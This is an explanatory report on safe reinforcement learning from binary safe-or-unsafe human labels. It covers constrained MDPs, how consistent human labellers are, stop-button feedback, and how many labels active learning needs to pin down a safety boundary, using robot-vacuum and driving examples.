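# Learning what is safe from yes-or-no human labels in reinforcement learning

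## What does it mean to learn safety from safe-or-unsafe labels?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do to earn it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it also matters to perform reasonably or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most researchers express those constraints using a second number, called a cost, which somebody has to design or measure. In a smaller line of work, people instead say only whether an action in a given situation is safe or unsafe, and the agent has to learn the limits from those answers.

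*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) explains the idea with a cleaning robot that must learn to vacuum a house. The robot should clean as much floor as it can in a given time, but it should not run over electrical cords, vacuum up the owner's belongings, or roll off the staircase, which could damage it.

### Rewards and costs

At each step the robot is in a state, which in practice is whatever its camera and sensors register, and it takes an action, such as moving forward, turning or staying put. It then receives a reward, a number such as the area of floor it just cleaned. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one complete cleaning run. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, and a contiguous part of a trajectory is a segment. The next state depends on the current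 state and action, and possibly on chance, since a wheel can slip on a wet tile. This setup is a Markov decision process. The agent, here the robot, has to find a policy with high expected total reward without knowing in advance how its actions will affect what happens in the house.

A robot with no other objective will cross a cord whenever the floor beyond is dirty enough. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each hazard, but a house contains a great many small prohibitions, and as *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) notes, it may be difficult or impossible to engineer a reward function that encodes them all. The usual remedy keeps the task and the safety apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has, besides the reward $r$, a cost $c$ for undesirable behaviour at each step and a cost threshold $\xi$. In the notation of Wachi,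 Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^{h}\, r(s_h,a_h)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^{h}\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $H$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all episodes the policy might produce. The goal is to find the policy that cleans the most floor on average, among those whose average cost is at most $\xi$. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism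 for research on safe exploration, and many of the best-known methods start from this formula.

### Why a designer may be unable to write the cost

Someone still has to supply $c$. The first difficulty is foreseeing every hazard, because any hazard the designer forgets has a cost of zero and the robot is not penalized for it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. The reward is easy to define (the time to the destination), but a cost function would have to cover every kind of dangerous driving, from aggressive lane changes to risky overtakes, and people disagree about what counts as dangerous.

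The designer also has to put all hazards on one scale, because the formula adds their costs into one sum. Suppose, with invented figures and no discounting, that crossing a cord costs 0.1, a fall down the stairs costs 1, and the threshold is an average of 0.2 per run. A robot that crosses two cords in every run and never falls meets the constraint exactly, and so does one that never crosses a cord but falls down the stairs in one run out of five. Few owners would find the two robots equally acceptable. To reflect that difference, the designer has to choose better costs, which requires knowing how many cord crossings are as bad as one fall.

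The cost must also be measurable at every step. The robot has only an image, not a sensor that detects when it is about to swallow an earring, and Bennett and colleagues observe that a safety rule is hard to define in advance from such sensory input. For the car, Chirra and colleagues add that the cost must account for every neighbouring vehicle and pedestrian, which can require too much computation even in a detailed simulator. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) makes the more general point that rewards and costs are rarely observable in many real domains.

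### The safety function and its labels

The alternative starts from a cruder object. Bennett and colleagues assume that there is a true safety function

$$f^{\star}: \mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\to\{+1,-1\},$$

which assigns to every state-action pair (a situation together with an action the robot could take there) either $+1$ for safe or $-1$ for unsafe. "Forward, at the top of the stairs" is $-1$; "turn left, at the top of the stairs" may well be $+1$. Nobody has this function written down. A safety label is a single value of it, one yes-or-no judgement, and the learning problem is to recover enough of the function from a limited number of labels to keep the robot out of trouble. Sign conventions vary from author to author: Chirra and colleagues use a cost that is 1 for an unsafe pair and 0 for a safe one, which carries the same information the other way up.

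Bennett and colleagues treat safety as something people define, so an unsafe action is one the owner would call unsafe. Other researchers define safety by what can physically happen. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which concerns updates to an already trained policy, counts a state-action pair as unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. The two definitions can give different labels. If the floor near the stairs is slightly slippery, and moving forward sends the robot over the edge once in ten thousand tries, the action is unsafe under the second definition, but an owner looking at a picture of the landing might label it safe.

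The theory assumes an idealised labeller, called the labelling oracle, which takes a state-action pair and returns the true value of $f^{\star}$ without error. Human labellers are slower and sometimes wrong. Bennett and colleagues let the agent query the oracle as often as it likes between episodes, but only about states it has already observed. This restriction is practical because if states are camera images, for example, nobody can list every possible image beforehand or ask about one that hasn't been taken.

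A person may also label something longer than a single pair. Chirra and colleagues show their evaluator a whole trajectory, cut it into segments of equal length, and collect one label for each segment. In simple environments, a single label can cover the entire trajectory. They count a segment as unsafe if the agent meets an unsafe state anywhere in it. They decided against having the evaluator count the unsafe states or judge by overall impression, because they considered both more likely to yield inconsistent answers. Gong and colleagues also give each segment one safe-or-unsafe label.

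Labeling longer segments requires fewer labels. A run of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 labels if the owner judges each step, 20 if she judges segments of 50 steps, and one if she judges the whole run. However, longer segments make unsafe labels less precise. Under the rule of Chirra and colleagues, a "safe" label on a segment means that every step in it is safe, but an "unsafe" label doesn't identify which of the 50 steps made it unsafe.

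### Three requirements under one name

Yes-or-no safety labels do not determine what the agent must achieve with them, and the literature contains at least three answers. Bennett and colleagues call a policy safe if it takes no unsafe action anywhere. Chirra and colleagues also work from yes-or-no judgements, but they call a policy safe if its expected cumulative cost is within the threshold.

One meaning of safety is low average cost, which is the constraint in the CMDP formula. When the cost is 1 for an unsafe state-action pair and 0 otherwise, the sum in the formula is the number of unsafe steps (discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1), and the threshold caps how many the robot may take on average.

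A stricter demand is that the robot take no unsafe action at any step:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[f^{\star}(s_h,a_h)=+1\big]=1 \quad \text{for every step } h .$$

Between the two lies a requirement on the episode as a whole. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where the designer states $\delta$ in advance, the run must contain no unsafe action from beginning to end:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big[f^{\star}(s_h,a_h)=+1 \text{ for all } h\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

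Wachi and colleagues call the last a joint chance constraint, and write it in terms of unsafe states instead of pairs.

Two imaginary robots show how these requirements differ. Robot A spends one step on a cord in every run. Robot B avoids cords in 99 out of 100 runs, but in the other it gets tangled and spends 100 steps on a cord. Both average one unsafe step per run, so both satisfy an average-cost constraint with a threshold of 1 and no discounting. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, B meets the whole-episode requirement, but A fails it because every run includes an unsafe step. Neither robot meets the every-step requirement.

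Capping the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability that a run contains any, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. A designer who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe step can therefore cap the expected number at 0.05. Wachi and colleagues class this as a conservative approximation, since it also rejects acceptable policies, including Robot B. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid robots and drones in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about collisions, where a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic requirement but the two are not equivalent. The bound also requires that costs not be discounted. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a fall down the stairs at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same fall at the start. The three requirements coincide only when the threshold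 is zero, because an average of non-negative costs can be zero only if every cost is zero.

An agent can be very likely to act safely at each step and still be unlikely to complete a long run without an unsafe step. If each step were independently safe with probability 0.999, a run of 1,000 steps would be entirely safe only about 37 per cent of the time.

Surveys disagree about whether constraints at every step are easier to work with than cumulative ones. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) rates them as significantly harder, because the policy has to stay within the safe region under every random outcome. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier to handle, in theory and in practice. The two surveys are probably judging different kinds of difficulty. A robot will find it hard to never err, but an every-step constraint is simple to check one pair at a time,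 and a label on a pair provides that check. Wachi and colleagues also expect requirements that hold with certainty to bring higher safety but usually lower reward.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Each requirement can apply to the finished policy, to the whole period of learning, or to both. Ordinary reinforcement learning is almost inherently dangerous during training, because the agent finds out what is bad by doing it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that would have to bump into a post to learn not to. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing reinforcement learning agents, and said it hoped for a car that would learn to avoid accidents without having any.

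Results often cover either safety during training or the safety of the final policy, but not both. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons look at the reward and cost of the final policy, which is a separate measure from the average cost over all of training. A cleaning robot that breaks forty possessions in its first month and none afterwards would have a final-policy cost of zero. Guarantees during training also vary with the safety requirement. Wachi and colleagues tabulate methods that learn while interacting with their environment. Only one of the methods for the average-cost problem has a guarantee during training, compared with nine of the ten for the requirement that every step be safe with certainty.

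An agent that learns entirely from old recordings or in a simulator cannot hurt anyone during training. But Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that it can still enter unsafe states once deployed if what it learned from human feedback left out some safety requirement.

### Five properties to ask of a method

Bennett and colleagues want the following of any method for the cleaning robot, and for other applications in which people define what is safe:

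1. The agent takes no unsafe action, even during training.
2. It learns the safety function from feedback on states it has observed, since nobody can write that function down beforehand.
3. It asks for as little feedback as possible, because the labels come from people.
4. The feedback is binary, which they take to be more natural for people than numbers.
5. It asks only between episodes, because the robot may have to act in real time with nobody watching.

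They argued that no earlier method provably had all five. Some assumed the safety function was fully known, some learned from numeric feedback, and some relied on a person who watched every action and could step in. They designed their algorithm, SABRE, to have all five.

The first two properties are compatible because each label applies to a state-action pair, so the robot can learn that the stairs are dangerous without going down them. It may stop at the top of the stairs, record what it sees, and later ask about "forward" in that state, although it never moved forward. It needs a harmless action to take in the meantime, and a vacuum cleaner can simply stay put. Labels on segments and trajectories don't allow this, because a person can call a stretch of behaviour unsafe only after it has happened, in the house or in a simulator. Chirra and colleagues, who work with segments, ask for feedback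 that is binary, sparing and collected between rounds, much as Bennett and colleagues do, but they don't list a ban on unsafe actions during training.

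## What can people reliably judge?

Bennett and colleagues ask for yes-or-no feedback because they expect it to come more naturally to people than numbers. Chirra and colleagues also use it in RLSF, their algorithm for learning a cost from labelled segments, and say research has shown that people are less consistent when they give numeric feedback. This claim matters because a yes or no carries less information than a number, and greater consistency is supposed to make up for the loss. The evidence for the claim is thin, and most of it concerns good and bad behaviour, not safe and unsafe behaviour.

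### Where the claim comes from

For support, Chirra and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human choices between video clips. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds each. For each pair, they picked the better clip, declared a tie, or said they could not compare the two. They took three to five seconds per pair on average.

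Christiano and colleagues write that they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, but they give no human data for this. Their experiment comparing the two formats used a program instead of people. The program returned the true total reward of each clip, and the learner had to fit either those totals or the comparisons they implied. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so much in size that the exact totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Because a program is perfectly consistent in both formats, the experiment tested only what a neural network can fit, not what a person can judge.

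A bigger mismatch is that Christiano and colleagues contrasted numerical scores with comparisons between clips, whereas a safety label, like a score, is an absolute judgement of a single clip. People may still use two options more consistently than eleven, but this work doesn't address that. Comparisons can't simply replace labels either. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a person who has to choose between two poor clips can't say that both are bad. For example, someone may prefer a clip of a robot falling down half the stairs to one of it falling down all of them, even though both falls are unsafe.

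Chirra and colleagues label a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. They cite the same paper by Christiano and colleagues to support their claim that this rule gives more consistent answers than the alternatives. The rule is easy to state and probably easy to apply, but Christiano and colleagues collected preferences and did not compare ways of labelling safety.

Later papers differ in how confidently they repeat the case for comparisons. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes numeric scores as more prone than comparisons to inconsistency between annotators and to bias from the order of the examples. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) more cautiously attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier.

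### Asking the same question twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct comparison of two-option and many-option ratings in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*. They recruited 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half clicked "good" or "bad" after each three-second clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. Everyone watched 200 clips, and the second hundred repeated the first hundred in the same order. The researchers didn't tell participants about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice it.

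The table shows the share of clips on which participants repeated their earlier answer. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the share expected from someone who picks each option at random with equal probability.

| Format, and what counts as a match | Self-agreement | Random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
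| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

The claim that yes-or-no labels are more consistent than numerical ratings is literally true, but weaker than it sounds. The labels are much more consistent if only exact matches count, but the difference disappears if ratings within two points of each other also count as matches. Which standard is fair depends on how the program uses the answer. Changing a 6 to a 7 hardly affects a learner that treats the number as a cost, whereas flipping a yes-or-no label reverses the answer.

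The 76.3 per cent also gives a rough idea of how noisy a single label is. Suppose that each person has one settled opinion of each clip and clicks the wrong button with probability $e$, independently each time. Her two answers match if both are right or both are slips, so

$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.763, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e\approx 0.14 .$$

That is about one label in seven, on a task the researchers had picked for being easy to understand.

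However, people's opinions are not always settled. Between the two sessions, 33 of the 45 people in the good-or-bad group and 41 of the 45 in the numeric group shifted their average answer by more than a small cutoff (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10). After correcting for the number of tests, Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant change in 15 people in the good-or-bad group and 27 in the numeric group. Fewer people drifted when they had only two options, but a third of them still did within half an hour.

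Although good-or-bad labels were steadier than scores, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two tracked the quantities that standard learning algorithms try to estimate. They then wrote a filter that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and keeps a measure of strength. Robots trained on the filtered scores earned 4.22 more reward on average than robots trained on labels, on a scale that ran from −50 to 14. Without the filter, robots trained on scores earned about 0.9 less than those trained on labels.

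### Speed and effort

White and colleagues compared good-or-bad ratings with pairwise choices. Each of their 20 participants spent 30 minutes on each format, in random order, teaching one of three simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. They gave about 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute, and said in a questionnaire that comparing was more demanding and discouraging. They were evenly split on which format they liked more. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better.

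Much of that saving probably comes from watching one clip instead of two. In the study by Yu and colleagues, everyone watched single clips. The group that rated them good or bad took 29 minutes 22 seconds on average, and the group that gave numeric ratings took 29 minutes 56 seconds. This 34-second difference is no real evidence that people find it easier to choose between two options than among eleven.

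White and colleagues did not measure whether their participants were consistent. They did vary the number of rating classes from two to eight, with one author as the only rater and three runs per setting. Three to seven classes gave better results than two or eight. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater who knows the method, but like the filtered scores of Yu and colleagues, it suggests that people can supply somewhat more than a yes or no.

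### Whether people agree with each other

People can be consistent in their own judgements and still draw the line between good and bad in different places. Yu and colleagues compared each participant with the 44 others in the same group. On average, a participant's answers differed significantly from those of 58 per cent of the others in the good-or-bad group, and 84 per cent in the numeric group. The test compares how often two people said "good", regardless of which clips they were judging, so it mostly detects differences in generosity. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, describe this as a standing weakness of thumbs-up ratings, because one evaluator's thumbs-up may not mean the same as another's, while a comparison has the same meaning whoever makes it. Their results come from a mathematical model and simulations, not from a study of raters.

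Annotators can use the same rating scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic quality rather than safety, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. Rankings from pairwise choices matched the group consensus somewhat better (correlations of 0.777 to 0.923) than rankings from scores (0.714 to 0.870). Yes-or-no labels would stop annotators from using more or less of the scale than others, but not from drawing the line between yes and no in different places.

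Two benchmarks report how well annotators agree when comparing pairs of AI agents' behaviour. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators used written rubrics to choose the better of two agent trajectories, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An automatic check had already removed pairs on which model judges did not confirm the preference, probably including many of the close calls. In *RideWay* (2026), two annotators judged which agent had used its tools more efficiently. Their agreement was only moderate, and was measured on just 23 pairs. The researchers expect the highest achievable agreement to be lower for efficiency than for clear-cut questions of correctness.

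I expect the same of safety labels. Most people would probably agree on whether a robot ran over a cord, but not on whether it passed too close to a baby.

To tell differences of opinion from slips, a study must ask the same people the same question twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), in which participants picked suitable robot actions from a list, repeated 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for this purpose. If two people disagree in the same way both times, they hold different views, whereas a change in one person's answer is noise.

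### Safety labels from people and from scripts

The studies above did not test judgments of safety. Researchers who train agents on safety labels have mostly generated those labels with scripts. Chirra and colleagues used a script that read the simulator's true cost and answered as an ideal evaluator would. They acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that tests with human subjects would be valuable. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) learn from accept-or-reject labels on whole or partial trajectories, but they also generated the labels for their main experiments from the simulator's cost.

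Low and colleagues ran one small experiment with a human labeller. The agent, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, had to stay upright for 150 steps. The researchers switched off the ordinary reward, so the agent learned from the labels alone. The labeller watched recordings and marked a trajectory as a violation if the runner fell over. Each method got 100 labelled trajectories in each of three runs, and the labeller then judged the final policies without knowing which method had produced them. On average, 66.7 per cent of the TraCeS trajectories had no falls, compared with 50.0 per cent for RLSF and 33.3 per cent for a simpler baseline.

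The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each had only three runs, with standard deviations of 17.0, 8.2 and 26.2 points. The experiment shows that an agent can learn something useful from a hundred human labels. It provides little evidence about human reliability, because Low and colleagues describe a single annotator and report no repeated labels. The question was also about as easy as a safety question can be, since anyone can see a fall and the annotator judged it after it had happened.

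In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the performance of trajectories. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with nearly the same true return, which a simulated teacher would not do. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. That is encouraging for experiments that use simulated teachers, but a few misjudged runs of average quality harm a learner less than a missed hazard such as a staircase.

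### Why a label goes wrong

Lack of context is one cause of unreliable judgments. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand the situation in a very short clip, and that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Their agent never got past the first level of the Atari game Qbert with human feedback, and they suspect that the short clips were confusing. The same problem arises on RLSF's hardest tasks. Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments for the driving scenarios and the tasks with small obstacles, because longer segments would have given the learner too little information. A person labelling these segments would have to judge isolated moments, which can hide important context. In an example from Low and colleagues, a car that leaves its lane at low speed to avoid a pothole may be driving well, but the same swerve at high speed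 on a clear road is unacceptable.

A person who labels an action before it happens also has to foresee what it leads to. When a robot vacuum cleaner is two steps from the top of the stairs, moving forward is harmless if it then stops, so the right label depends on a policy the owner doesn't know. She may also misjudge the physics, for example when a slightly slippery landing looks safe in a picture. Finished trajectories are easier to label because they require only hindsight.

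When hazards are rare, even a small error rate can make most "unsafe" labels wrong. In an invented example, one state-action pair in a thousand is unsafe, and the labeller mislabels 2 per cent of safe pairs and 2 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100,000 pairs, she correctly flags 98 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flags 1,998 safe ones. About 95 per cent of her "unsafe" labels are therefore wrong, even though her overall accuracy is 98 per cent.

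White and colleagues name fatigue as an open problem. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught participants two unfamiliar task domains and then a particular way of judging behaviour, but the training did not influence their choices. The researchers suspect mental overload, and participants' survey answers are consistent with that but don't prove it. The number of labels used in scripted experiments suggests how much fatigue could matter. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF on one walking task, it used 15,227 labelled trajectories on average. At White's rate of 14 ratings a minute, labelling that many would take about 18 hours without a break, and that rate was for clips of only one or two seconds.

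### The stop signal

A person watching the robot live can press a stop button, and *Learning constraints from human stop-feedback in reinforcement learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) uses these stops as its source of information. Stops are natural to ask for, since a supervisor would want the button anyway, but as safety labels they arrive at the wrong time.

Suppose the robot takes ten steps a second and the owner needs between half a second and a second and a half to notice trouble and react. If she presses the button at step 200, the unsafe action probably happened between steps 185 and 195. A program that attaches the label to step 200 wrongly records the cord crossing as safe and whatever the robot did next, perhaps rolling across bare floor, as unsafe. It is better to treat the stop as a label on a stretch of behaviour. Low and colleagues treat their partial labels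 this way. If a trajectory was acceptable up to step 20 but no longer acceptable at step 40, the first violation lies somewhere in steps 21 to 40.

People also react early. Yu and colleagues refer to earlier research in which human reward signals related both to past actions and to future rewards. An owner who sees the robot heading for the stairs will press the button before it gets there, so the recording contains no unsafe step. Her label reflects what she expected to happen next, and the program can't find out whether she was right, because she stopped the robot first.

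Silence is hard to interpret too. If the labeller doesn't press the button, the robot may have behaved well, or she may not have been watching. Bennett and colleagues require feedback between episodes, which avoids the timing problem because the labeller can take her time over each recorded state. Yu and colleagues also let labellers take their time over each clip, so their 14 per cent figure includes no error from delay.

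### Which errors more labels can remove

A simple model helps to sort these causes. Let $d(s,a)$ be how far a pair lies beyond the true boundary of safety, positive if it is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Suppose that person $j$, on her $k$-th look at the pair, says "unsafe" whenever the following sum is above zero:

$$d(s,a)+b(s,a)+t_j+\varepsilon_{jk} .$$

The term $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is a momentary slip, $t_j$ is her personal strictness, and $b(s,a)$ is a mistake that everybody makes about this particular pair.

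Slips are comparatively easy to correct for. If each label is wrong 14 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three labels is wrong about 5 per cent of the time and a majority of five about 2 per cent, though this takes three or five times the work. A learner can also allow for slips without collecting more labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people sometimes err however obvious the right answer is.

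Low and colleagues tested how much of this noise their method tolerates by randomly flipping labels on four simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. Under the hidden rule behind the labels, a trajectory was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. The table gives the average cost of the resulting policies.

| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
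|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise. That is fair for Ant, AntRun and CarRun up to 10 per cent noise, though AntRun's reward fell by about a quarter at that level. Hopper broke the limit at every noise level, and at 20 per cent three of the four tasks were over it. Results also varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for Hopper at 20 per cent was 55.2). The slip rate estimated from the button-pressing study falls between the last two columns. It comes from a different task and question, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that human noise is too small to matter.

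Correcting for a labeller's personal strictness requires labels from more people, because further labels from the same person will reflect the same strictness. With enough labellers, strict and lenient judgements roughly cancel, and the majority vote reflects a typical standard. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose safety function the robot should learn. If the owner of a house decides what counts as safe there, the robot should learn her strictness too, and strangers' votes would make it less likely to match her standard.

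Collecting more labels does not remove $b(s,a)$. If a rug hides a cord from the camera, a hundred people will label "forward" as safe, and the safety classifier will learn to predict "safe" with high confidence. Different information helps, such as another camera angle or a record of what happened the last time the robot went that way. Part of the error from delayed stop signals also remains however many labels are collected, because nearly everyone reacts after the event, so the errors are in the same direction.

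Labellers in the human studies sometimes shared a bias. In Christiano and colleagues' work on the driving game Enduro, labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, even though the game gives points only for passing them. This helped the agent by giving it hints that the game's score didn't. In the button-pressing study, 48 of the 90 participants became more generous in the second session and 26 became harsher. A drift towards generosity in safety labels would teach the agent that some unsafe actions are safe. Low and colleagues' noise test doesn't cover this case, because labels flipped at random err in both directions and the errors aren't concentrated on any particular hazard.

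## What is lost when a number becomes a yes or no?

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how far an action is from the safety limit, as a numeric safety reading can, or how much harm the action would do, as a numeric cost can. Collecting more labels can often make up for the missing distance, and sometimes only a few more are needed, but no number of labels can show how serious the harm would be.

### What the labels leave open

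Before any learning starts, the designer chooses a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate safety functions. Each label then rules some of them out. Bennett and colleagues use the standard name, version space, for the candidates that still fit a set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: f(s,a)=c \text{ for every } (s,a,c)\in\mathcal{D}\}.$$

Here $c$ is the label that the pair $(s,a)$ received. For each action $a$, the region of disagreement contains the states on which two surviving candidates still differ:

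$$\mathrm{RD}^{a}(\mathcal{D})=\{s: f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a) \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{D})\}.$$

Outside this region, the agent can be certain because every surviving candidate gives the same answer and one of them is the true function. This holds only if the designer included the true function in $\mathcal{F}$; otherwise, the candidates can all agree on a wrong answer.

Bennett and colleagues illustrate what binary feedback loses with a single action and a state described by one number. A hidden score is a linear function of the state, and the action is safe wherever the score is positive. In one panel of their figure, the learner gets noisy readings of the score, and in the other it gets exact safe-or-unsafe labels. The readings leave a far smaller region of disagreement despite the noise, because a line fitted through them shows roughly where the score crosses zero, even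 if no reading comes from near that point. With the exact labels, every state between the safe cluster and the unsafe cluster stays uncertain.

### Looking for a speed limit

The difference is easy to calculate for a car whose speed $v$ ranges from 0 (stopped) to 1 (top speed). Driving is safe up to an unknown limit $v^{\star}$ and unsafe above it.

Suppose a sensor gives exact readings of a score $k(v^{\star}-v)$, where the positive constant $k$ is also unknown. The score is 0.8 at speed 0.1 and 0.6 at speed 0.2. It falls by 0.2 for every 0.1 of speed, so it reaches zero at the limit, 0.5. Two readings are enough to find the limit, even though the car never drove faster than 0.2.

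Two numerical readings can locate the limit largely because the score is assumed to follow a straight line. If the true score were $1-4v^2$, which depends on the square of speed as braking distance does, the limit would still be 0.5, but the readings at speeds 0.1 and 0.2 would be 0.96 and 0.84. A line through those two points would put the limit at 0.9. Two "safe" labels at the same speeds could not produce this mistake, because they leave every limit from 0.2 to 1 open.

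Labels alone show only that $v^{\star}$ lies between the highest speed labelled safe and the lowest speed labelled unsafe, so the other labels add nothing. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, measure the difficulty of a learning problem by the size of the smallest subset of labels that leaves the same version space. Here that subset never has more than two labels.

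If someone labels $n$ speeds chosen at random, the chance that none of them falls within a distance $x$ above the limit is $(1-x)^n$. Adding up this chance over all distances gives an average empty stretch of about $1/(n+1)$ above the limit, and the same below it, unless $v^{\star}$ is very close to 0 or 1. The average gap is therefore

$$\frac{2}{n+1},$$

or about 0.02 for 100 labels. The hundred labels cut the range into 101 pieces with an average length of about 0.01, but the limit is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one, which doubles the figure.

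Choosing which speeds to label takes far fewer labels than picking them at random. In a binary search, the human labels 0.5 first, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on, halving the gap each time. Six labels leave a gap of 0.016 and seven leave 0.008, whereas random labelling needs about 200 labels to bring the average gap down to 0.01. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the general rule for a threshold on a line. An error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ random labels but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen ones, so binary search needs about 20 labels to match a million random ones.

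A robot that may ask only about states it has observed can't always ask the ideal question, but it can skip cases it has already settled. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a rule for this, known as CAL, in which the learner takes cases as they come and requests labels only for those in the region of disagreement.

Suppose 1,000 speeds arrive at random and the limit is 0.5. When speed number $k$ arrives, the chance that it needs a label equals the average gap left by the $k-1$ speeds before it. That gap is about $2/k$, less a small correction because it can't extend below 0 or above 1. The expected number of labels is

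$$\sum_{k=1}^{1000}\frac{2-2\cdot 2^{-k}}{k}\;\approx\; 2(7.485)-2(0.693)\;\approx\;13.6 .$$

About 14 labels leave a gap of 0.002, the same as labelling all 1,000 speeds would. Doubling the number of speeds halves the gap and requires only about 1.4 more labels.

### When the saving disappears

How well CAL works depends on the disagreement coefficient, which is defined using the candidates that differ from the truth on at most a fraction $r$ of cases. The share of cases on which any of these candidates disagree is divided by $r$, and the coefficient is the largest value this ratio reaches as $r$ varies. For the speed limit, the candidates within $r$ of the truth disagree over a stretch of $r$ on each side, so the coefficient is 2. Dasgupta reports a bound on CAL's label count that grows with the coefficient, the richness of the candidate set, and the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. SABRE's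 label bound has a similar logarithm. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for decision trees, which could serve as safety classifiers.

For some simple problems the coefficient is very large. Suppose a trailer sways dangerously only at speeds between 0.60 and 0.61, and the candidates are all possible unsafe bands. Until somebody labels a speed inside the true band, every label is "safe", and a narrow band could lie in any gap between the labelled speeds, so CAL has to request a label for every new speed. With random speeds, it takes 100 labels on average to hit the band, and only then can CAL find the band's two edges quickly. Dasgupta shows that the coefficient for such a problem is at least one divided by the band's share of cases, which here is 100. Many household hazards are more like the trailer's band than the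 speed limit.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies a different request, in which the learner asks for a counterexample that a given set of candidates gets wrong. The paper shows that, for intervals on a line, this can be exponentially more powerful than asking for labels. An owner who knows about the sway can name a speed at which it happens. But she must think of the hazard unprompted, which a designer who missed it also failed to do.

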